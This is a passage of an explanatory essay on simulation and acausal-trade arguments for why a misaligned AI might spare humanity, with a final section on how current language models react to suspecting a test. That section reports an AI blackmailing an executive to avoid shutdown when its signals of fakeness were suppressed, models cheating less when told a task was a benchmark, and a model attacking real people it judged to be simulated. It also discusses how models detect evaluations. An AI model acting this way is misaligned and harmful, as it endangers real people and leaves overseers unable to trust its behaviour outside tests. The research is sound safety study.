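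But the Oracle reasons that a simulation containing only an Oracle and its observations would take very little compute, so there may be millions of them for every real crisis. It concludes that it is probably in one. It also works out that the aliens' values are more common across the universe than human ones, so its simulators probably favour the aliens and would show it a disappointed President if it recommended war and a satisfied one if it recommended giving in. It therefore predicts that giving in will lead to approval. The humans follow its advice, and the aliens enslave real people.

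Part of the problem is that the Oracle and the humans have different evidence. A farmer who loses his home to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed, but it thinks he is probably only a sentence that somebody gave it.

Matolcsi sees a bigger problem in the question the humans asked. They asked for a probability, so a million simulations that need few resources count a million times as much as one real crisis. If they had asked which choice would have the best consequences, weighting each case by how much depended on the choice, the real crisis would have largely determined the answer, because it decides the future of actual planets.

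The simulators in the story influence the Oracle without rewarding anyone. The Oracle cares only about predicting correctly, so they can influence it just by controlling what it sees, whereas the paperclip maker would need a reward in real planets. Matolcsi adds that all possible simulators would like us to hand over power to an AI that works out what simulators value, weights those values by how common they are among simulators, and then serves them.

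One of his readers had a related worry that an AI that accepts arguments like the reward scheme might do whatever anyone with a story about hidden rewards asked, and that other agents would exploit it long before it could take over the world. Another reader replied that the scheme doesn't rely on fooling the AI, because accepting the deal really would get it more resources. This is a good answer if there are simulators who give the reward, but the AI has to judge that for itself, and a mistake could make it easy to manipulate.

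Matolcsi thinks none of this is likely to matter in practice for some time, because a truthful Oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons. His remedy would also affect the paperclip maker. If it weighs each possibility by how much its choice would change there, neither imagined aliens nor humans can steer it with simulations that take few resources to run, and they would have to give it something it values in return.

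## Whether successful civilisations could and would pay

How much simulators would have to give an AI with linear values depends on how much it loses by sparing its creators. In the earlier examples, it loses one planet. The loss could be far larger, because the AI may also lose time.

### What a delay costs

The quickest way to colonise the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. An AI that spares the humans may have to expand more slowly, and in the meantime the expansion of space will carry some distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi uses the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that this happens to about three galaxies each year, or one part in five billion of everything we could reach.

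The AI could lose more by waiting if aliens are expanding towards us, because they will claim more territory every year. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one of them would already have taken the Earth. He concludes that a year's delay would reduce the resources the AI could reach by at most one part in 100 million. This is a rough figure, and the loss could be a few times larger because the volume of a region grows with the cube of its radius.

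For an AI that could reach $10^{22}$ stars, one part in 100 million is 100 trillion stars, and ten planets would not make up for losing them. Matolcsi therefore says that if an AI cares about delay, the simulators should find out how much it expects to lose and promise it significantly more.

He suspects many AIs wouldn't lose so much. They may need the time anyway to solve their own alignment problem, and they could build their factories on Mars in the meantime. Habryka, who commented on the post, was more worried that someone else might build a hostile AI during the delay. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who agrees with much of the proposal, thinks most of the loss comes early, while the AI is still fairly weak. The sunlight the Earth uses matters only much later.

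### The minimum payment

The earlier condition for the AIs to gain by sparing their creators was $pNr > (1-p)c$, where $c$ is a real AI's loss and $Nr$ is each successful civilisation's total reward. For a year's delay, $c$ is one part in 100 million, or $10^{-8}$. With a success rate of $p = 0.1$, each successful civilisation has to offer more than

$$Nr = \frac{1-p}{p}\,c = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times 10^{-8} = 9 \times 10^{-8}$$

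of its resources, or nine parts in 100 million. There are nine failures for every success, so each successful civilisation has to cover nine delays.

Matolcsi thinks that people who are alive now and afraid for their families could easily raise one part in ten million, just above this minimum. His simple model divides the universe equally among everyone alive, so eighty people could cover one part in 100 million by giving up their whole shares. The table extends his model to other success rates, assuming eight billion people and a year's delay.

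| Share of civilisations that succeed | Minimum payment by each one | People who would have to give up their whole share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 part in 100 million | 80 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 parts in 100 million | 720 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 part in 100,000 | About 80,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1% | About 80 million |
| 1 in 100 million | Almost everything | Almost everyone |

Nelson's Open Promise of 2007 allowed for one part in 100,000, which would be just enough to compensate for a year's delay if one in a thousand civilisations succeeded. If fewer than about one in 100 million succeeded, the successful ones couldn't compensate for that delay even by giving away everything they had. They could still compensate for a planet at much lower success rates.

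A commenter called quetzal_rainbow objected that there are too many possible AIs to reward. If it takes 100 bits of information to describe a misaligned AI's goals, there are $2^{100}$ possibilities, or about $10^{30}$, and no civilisation has ten planets to give each one. Matolcsi answered that each civilisation can instead choose one AI to reward at random, with probability proportional to how often AIs like it arise. If one takeover in $10^{30}$ produces an AI whose goal is to make a particular kind of paperclip, then about one reward in $10^{30}$ will go to AIs of that kind. Their expected losses and expected rewards shrink by the same factor, so the minimum reward doesn't change.

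### Seventy-five coincidences

The success rate matters most in this calculation, and Soares thinks it could be tiny even if our own chances look good. Suppose we give humanity a 50% chance of solving alignment. This could mean that humans succeed in half of the quantum branches that start from today. But we might also say 50% because we don't know how hard the problem is. In that case, nearly all branches succeed if civilisations like ours can muddle through, and nearly all fail if the problem is far beyond us, so we can't infer much from our 50% about how many succeed.

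An AI that really has taken over is likely to be in a world where the problem was too hard, and the branches where those same humans won may be extremely rare. Soares measures how rare by counting the quantum events, each with even odds, that had to go the humans' way. If they needed 75, only one branch in $2^{75}$ succeeded, or about one in $4 \times 10^{22}$. If a successful branch had $10^{22}$ stars and gave them all away, each failed branch would get only about a quarter of a star.

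Soares chose 75 because it is roughly the point at which survivors can no longer offer a star, not as an estimate of our prospects. He did guess that people about to die survive in an even smaller share of branches, counting only survivors they would regard as themselves. Branches that split off earlier include more successes, but their survivors are less like the people who died and have many more doomed worlds to care about.

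Matolcsi found it hard to believe that the outcome could be so firmly settled even five years ahead. For example, a war over Taiwan might halt chip production and give people more time to work on alignment. Success could be as rare as one in $2^{75}$ only if every such route to it were almost impossible.

Greenblatt estimated the share of branches that succeed by going back several decades. Suppose Soares's career lowers the risk of a takeover by one in ten billion. Quantum chance some 35 years ago (Greenblatt guessed at Soares's age) helped determine that Soares was born and not someone else. So at least roughly one in ten billion of the branches that split off around then should succeed, which is trillions of times as many as one in $2^{75}$. Greenblatt made a similar calculation for branches that split off ten years ago, where chance might have spared Soares a week of illness, and got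 one in ten trillion.

Greenblatt called the argument messy, and it supports only part of the proposal. At a success rate of one in ten billion, survivors who gave away everything could offer a trillion stars for each failed branch. That would more than compensate an AI for losing one planet, but a year's delay would lose it a hundred times as many stars as they could offer. Greenblatt acknowledged that such a low rate would make trade difficult.

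Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they began 50 years ago, since they could change who was born. His best guess was that they wouldn't be enough if they began today and the Earth is doomed, though he hadn't thought about it in detail.

Matolcsi also argued that Soares's view is hard to reconcile with his choice of career. If all the quantum chance of the last 50 years could change the odds of success by only one in $2^{75}$, then Soares's own existence could change them by no more than that, and he would do more good by buying bed nets to protect people from malaria. Soares replied that people can have good reason to work on a problem whose outcome is already determined, as long as they don't know the outcome. That is true, but he also accepted that his choices have a point because of the worlds where they make a difference. Success can't be so rare in those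 worlds, but an AI that has taken over may be in a world where his choices made no difference.

The AI might not know that, however. If it hasn't yet worked out how hard alignment was for humans, it has to allow that the problem was easy, that nearly every civilisation solved it, and that the AI is in one of their tests. A commenter called gb pointed out that the AI would need evidence about human intelligence to rule this out, and might have to commit itself before collecting any. Habryka answered that superintelligences trading at a distance can take as long as they need to work this out, but his answer doesn't cover the young AI that Matolcsi's scheme is aimed at. Matolcsi would also make some simulated humans less coordinated than we are, so that an AI surrounded by incompetent humans would suspect that more competent ones were running its world.

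### Counting other species

Other evolved species could pay instead of humans. Greenblatt suggested as a conservative estimate that evolved species end up with 1% of all resources and would spend a millionth of this on saving others from extermination. Multiplying these gives one part in 100 million of all resources, which is almost exactly the share lost to a year's delay.

Soares was willing to assume that evolved species keep control about 1% of the time, but not that they would spend a millionth of their wealth on strangers. He also expected competition for whatever the AI had to sell. In his example, another AI with a few planets left offers to make paperclips on two of them if the paperclip maker will make staples on one. Matolcsi expects such rival offers to be rare.

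### The bet

Soares also argued that successful civilisations wouldn't know whom to pay, because they would have to guess which civilisations had really existed and failed. He compared this to studying a box of gas that started out compressed in one corner and has since spread out. Describing a plausible starting arrangement of the particles is easy, but finding the actual one is almost impossible. He expected even a superintelligence to waste nearly all its offers on civilisations that had never existed.

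Matolcsi was frustrated enough to offer a $100 bet on this, with judges whom they both trusted. They never held it, because while they were working out the terms he persuaded Soares of two points:

- The simulators don't have to guess. They could watch for species that evolve in their own part of the universe, wait until one is about to release a misaligned AI, and use that AI for the test. Soares accepted that such AIs would be a fair sample of the ones that physics really produces.
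- Even if the simulators do have to guess, the AI should still accept the deal, provided that the simulation is convincing and that simulated AIs don't differ from real ones in what they want. It can't tell which kind it is, and AIs as a group end up with more resources if they accept.

Soares conceded that his earlier argument about whether payers could find the right AIs was simply wrong. His concession left open how many payers there are and how rich they are.

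Soares also thought the first point made the simulation unnecessary, and returned to his earlier hope of a direct sale to aliens. The aliens could introduce themselves and pay one star for the humans and a second for the humans to live around, instead of hiding and then giving the AI two stars if it had left one to the humans. He still expected such a future to be weird rather than nice, because some aliens would want humans for their own purposes, but he conceded that a significant share of the aliens might be honouring an agreement.

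Matolcsi still wanted some simulations, because an AI may eventually discover that no friendly aliens are within reach. The hope of selling to them would then give it no reason to keep anybody alive. If civilisations are also known to test AIs in simulations, the AI would still have to wonder whether it is in one.

### A pool of species

Greenblatt proposed that species could insure one another. In his simplest example, three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and their inhabitants are willing to spend up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. Suppose all three agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs on the others to spare their creators. A species then dies only if all three planets lose control, which lowers its chance of dying from 50% to 12.5%.

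Species on different planets don't need to communicate. Each would follow the policy that looked best before it knew how competent it was, and would expect others in the same position to do the same. Matolcsi later said that if he rewrote his post, he would present the scheme more strongly as this kind of insurance.

Soares objected that members of the insurance pool can find out how likely they are to fail by thinking a little longer, and that the competent ones will then leave. He argued that nobody would share a cancer policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour, though people might give him money as charity. Greenblatt replied that people would want to join at the age of ten, before they knew whether they would smoke. An updateless species would honour the agreement it would have wanted before it knew how likely it was to fail.

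The pool is also useless if everyone fails together. Suppose the same fact about computer science determines the outcome on all three planets in the example. Each species then has a 50% chance of dying with or without the agreement, because whenever one needs help, the others do too.

Greenblatt accepted that failures would be correlated but doubted that the correlation would be so strong. He imagined a pool of civilisations that look about as competent as ours and each face an 85% risk of takeover. Even if alignment turned out to be very hard, he expected more than one in a thousand to succeed, and by the table above they would need about a hundred-thousandth of their resources to cover a year's delay for the rest. Soares thought there was a decent chance that a much wiser civilisation could solve alignment but none like ours could. In that case, pooling with other species that look as doomed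 as we do would hardly help. Decision theory can't resolve this disagreement because it is about how hard alignment is.

Soares suggested that instead of paying the AI, insurers could simulate the lost civilisation in their own territory and let its people live on there. The commenter TsviBT asked how this differed from the original scheme. There may be no difference for someone who cares only that people like us go on living somewhere. But a rescue simulation gives the AI no reason to spare the original people, which clearly matters to anyone who wants them to survive on the original Earth.

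### Whether promises bind

By the time people are able to give up planets, they may no longer want to. Matolcsi is afraid now that an AI will kill everyone he loves, and giving up a few planets to prevent that seems an obviously good deal. But he worries that a million years after humanity has succeeded, when his friends are all safe, a more enlightened version of himself would rather fill those planets with happy people. He therefore wanted to commit himself in advance.

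Wei Dai replied that no one can make this commitment, because nothing they do today would force their future self to pay. It amounts to one person yelling at another to do something the other doesn't want to do. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, but would ignore that vow as an adult.

Matolcsi admitted that the promise isn't strictly binding but thought the example supported his view. If the child had solemnly promised to spend only one part in 100 million of the fortune on action figures, which would be ten dollars for a billionaire, the adult would probably keep the promise.

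Dai had two answers. First, we might keep such a promise because we suspect that we owe something to our former selves, but people in the future may not think so. Second, ten dollars means little to a billionaire because money has diminishing returns, but future utilitarians who value every star equally would see one part in 100 million as a real loss, however much they had left.

Dai's second answer is strong against a civilisation that has converged on linear values. It is weaker if people keep different values and control their own shares of its resources, since a few hundred sentimental people could then be enough, though they would still have to decide to do it.

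Turchin pointed out that the AI also won't know whether successful humans will pay, and argued that it should still take the deal if it thinks there is a 50% chance they will. This is right if the AI loses only a planet and stands to gain ten. If it also loses a year, the doubt matters much more, because it doubles the minimum payment at a success rate of one in ten to 18 parts in 100 million. Matolcsi's one part in ten million is then no longer enough.

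This is Nelson's "credibility gap", and Matolcsi's final promise doesn't close it. He says that if humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know. He will then argue for something like the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it, unless somebody has found a serious reason not to. That exception guards against blackmail, but it also gives an AI less reason to rely on the promise.

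A civilisation might pay without having promised to. Soares illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which someone is stranded in a desert and a driver who is good at reading people will give them a lift only if he expects to be paid in town. Once in town, the hitchhiker could walk away without paying. Soares says he would pay, and not because he had committed himself. When he imagines being someone who doesn't pay, he imagines dying in the desert. He expects that some competent civilisations will look at the points where their own history could have gone wrong and pay to save those branches for the same reason. If he is right, whether civilisations pay depends on how they reason, and the promises people make today matter mainly as evidence of that reasoning.

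### Deaths during the takeover

Matolcsi lists mass deaths during a takeover among the scheme's risks, and even a generous payment might not prevent them, although he doesn't see why an AI would need to hunt down everyone in Argentina. Greenblatt thinks changing how an AI takes over would require far more than one part in ten million, especially if the AI is racing others.

The AI would also have to decide whether to make its biggest sacrifices when it was least able to predict what distant civilisations would do. If they know that it can't predict them, they have no reason to offer a reward for what it does at that stage. Matolcsi thinks the deal would probably save humanity from extinction, while Soares expects an unaligned AI to kill everyone, but both accept that billions of people could die before any reward made a difference.

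## How current AI models respond to the thought of being watched

No AI has yet been in the paperclip maker's position, but researchers can study how today's language models respond to related ideas. In one project, researchers ask models to weigh human interests against the wishes of a cosmic host. Others have measured how often models suspect that their developers are testing them, and whether that suspicion changes their behavior.

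### Cosmic-host questions put to language models

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a 2026 follow-up to *what can we say about the cosmic host*, gives language models 30 moral dilemmas. Other language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. The models rank three answers to each dilemma. One puts human welfare first, another puts reducing suffering first, and the third follows whatever the cosmic host would prefer.

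The models answered first without special instructions and then with a constitution in the prompt, a long statement of the principles an AI should follow. The constitution began as 37 clauses modelled on the early published principles of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Six AI "delegates", each with a different philosophical outlook, proposed changes to every clause, and another model merged their proposals. One version of the final constitution was for an AI with a 10% credence in the host, and another was for an AI with a 90% credence.

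Without a constitution, Claude Opus 4.5 mostly put human welfare first, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly put reducing suffering first. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's answer 18% of the time, compared with 3–7% for the two Opus models and at most 11% for the GPT models. But it ranked that answer last 66% of the time.

The 90% constitution moved some models towards the host much more than others:

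| Model | Change in how often it chose the host's answer |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 percentage points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +10 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 |

The set has only 30 dilemmas, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so Gemini 3 Pro switched to the host's answer in about five and Opus 4.6 in about one. Most of the results come from three runs of the same set.

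The constitution sometimes changed a model's answers without making the model give more weight to the host. Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 points less often, and most of that shift went to reducing suffering. GPT-5.1 chose the host's answer less often. In a dilemma called "Empathy Engine", several models abandoned the host's answer because the constitution also told them to put preventing severe suffering above everything else. The justification from one of them, a version of Qwen3, was that an AI that tolerated torture would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation.

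The stated credence affected Gemini 3 Pro, which chose the host's answer only about 3% of the time under the 10% constitution. Its answers changed most under another constitution that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only updateless reasoning about which policies an agent should follow. It then chose the host's answer 25 percentage points more often. The project's author suspects that Gemini was responding to the decision theory. But this constitution also dropped the passages that protected humans and prioritized preventing suffering, which gave the model fewer reasons to choose the other two answers.

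A separate check used questions about Newcomb's problem from Oesterheld and colleagues (2024). Under the 90% constitution, three models favoured evidential over causal decision theory more often, by 29 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 12 for Opus 4.5 and six for GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5 evidently picked up some of the decision theory, though it hardly moved towards the host.

The project also recorded 12 conversations between models. In one, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated Bostrom's paper, and the copy instructed to be more sympathetic to the host had largely given up by about the 23rd turn. Gemini 3 Pro warned that someone could manipulate an AI by posing as the host, much as one of Matolcsi's readers feared that an AI might obey anyone with a story about hidden rewards. When three models talked without a constitution, none brought up the host or acausal trade.

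Some of these conversations are a reason not to read too much into the models' answers. In two discussions under the 10% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the document expressed a much higher credence. In one of them, the other models quoted the text to correct Gemini, and it accused them of making the quotes up.

The dilemmas measure which values a model puts first, not whether an AI with a goal of its own would give something up because simulators might reward it. The models may also be repeating familiar positions, since they learned from human writing, which includes plenty of science fiction and probably some of the debate about simulators. Even if a model reasoned its way to an answer, that answer would be weak evidence about a superintelligence with different training and goals. The results do bear on Habdank's proposal to give AIs a belief in simulators, because they suggest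 that a written worldview can have very different effects on different models. Training a model on that worldview might have a stronger effect than putting it in a prompt.

### How often models suspect a test

Current models think far more often about a more familiar kind of watcher, the people testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports results for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

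A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

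These measures may miss some cases. Anthropic said in its 2026 risk report that models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (reported in Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI found that six of its models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6–23.5% of comparable cases from real use. Every model therefore mentioned it more than twice as often in tests as in real use.

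Models can tell when they are being tested because tests contain clues. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions artificial data, inconsistent responses from software tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A model also has good reason to think tests are common, since developers publish descriptions of them.

An AI that suspects cosmic simulators has no such evidence, because it has no confirmed examples of simulated worlds from which to learn how they differ from real ones. It has to rely on arguments about how many simulations exist and how to count observers. A model that is good at spotting its developers' tests may therefore be no better than anyone else at judging whether its world is a simulation.

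### Whether the suspicion changes conduct

The clearest evidence that suspicion can restrain a model comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in July 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an affair by the executive who is about to shut it down. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности* reports that the model never blackmailed the executive, but that internal signals for "fake" and "fictional" appeared before it answered. When the researchers suppressed those signals, it sometimes blackmailed him or her. Suppressing them could have affected the model in other ways, but the result suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised the situation as staged.

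Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw it could exploit, so its lower cheating rate may be limited to tasks that look like tests of honesty.

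OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite effect when they studied whether models respect warnings. They compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

Part of the gap seems to come from what the models thought was being tested. They respected the warnings in 46.1% of all test runs, but in 61.3% of those where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. The rate fell to 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases match real cases only roughly and that six models is a small sample. The models' guesses also weren't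 assigned at random, so other differences between the runs could explain some of the variation.

An AI that thinks about simulators also has to guess what they would reward. OpenAI's models often guessed a test's purpose wrongly, even though they could see the test itself and had probably read about the methods of the people who wrote it. A superintelligence would be much better at guessing, but it would have far less evidence about what the simulators wanted.

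Researchers don't yet know how large these effects are across a model's overall behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 barely covers whether suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and describes it as prudent to act as if the consequences may be real. An AI that fully followed this advice wouldn't need to think about simulators when deciding how to treat people.

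### Mistaking real people for simulated ones

Suspecting a simulation can also make a model more dangerous. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model thought its surroundings were more likely real than not. It still appears to have concluded that the people were part of the test. AISI found no resulting harm.

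*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worse in Mythos 5.

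The second result suggests that the belief in a simulation was sometimes an excuse. If the model attacked even when it could say the victims were real, believing they were real would not have been enough to stop it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it thinks it is in a simulation.

Developers can also cause a model's mistakes about what is real. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the open internet. A model that has been told this has a much better reason to doubt that the people it encounters are real.

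Chowdhury argued that an AI that couldn't rule out a test would cooperate with humans. Mythos 5 thought it was in a test and attacked, but the test was of hacking, so it could reasonably have thought its testers wanted it to attack. In this it resembles an AI that expects its simulators to reward skill. If an AI killed its creators because it thought they were simulated, and they turned out to be real, it would be making a similar mistake, and no developers would be left to correct it.

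Newer models behaved better when researchers tested them in similar situations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being evaluated.

### Keeping deployed models in doubt

Some researchers want to use models' uncertainty about whether they are being tested. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes making the settings in which people use a model look more like safety tests. A misaligned AI that behaves well unless it is sure nobody is testing it may go on behaving well if it can never be sure.

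The proposal resembles Nelson's and Matolcsi's plans, with developers in place of simulators. Its advantage is that the watchers exist and the model knows something about them. Developers test models and retrain or withhold those that fail. An AI that wants to keep its goals therefore has a much stronger reason to worry about developers than about simulators, whose existence and wishes it can only guess at.

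The incidents with Mythos 5 suggest that making real use look more like a test could lead a model to treat more real people as props, especially if it thinks the test is about something other than how it treats them. Doubt about whether it is being tested is useful only if the model also expects its testers to care about the people involved.

The thought of being watched by their developers may also stop restraining AIs as they become more capable. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* argues that a superintelligence could see through any simulation its developers built. If so, it would have no reason to spare its developers just because they had a record of testing and retraining models.
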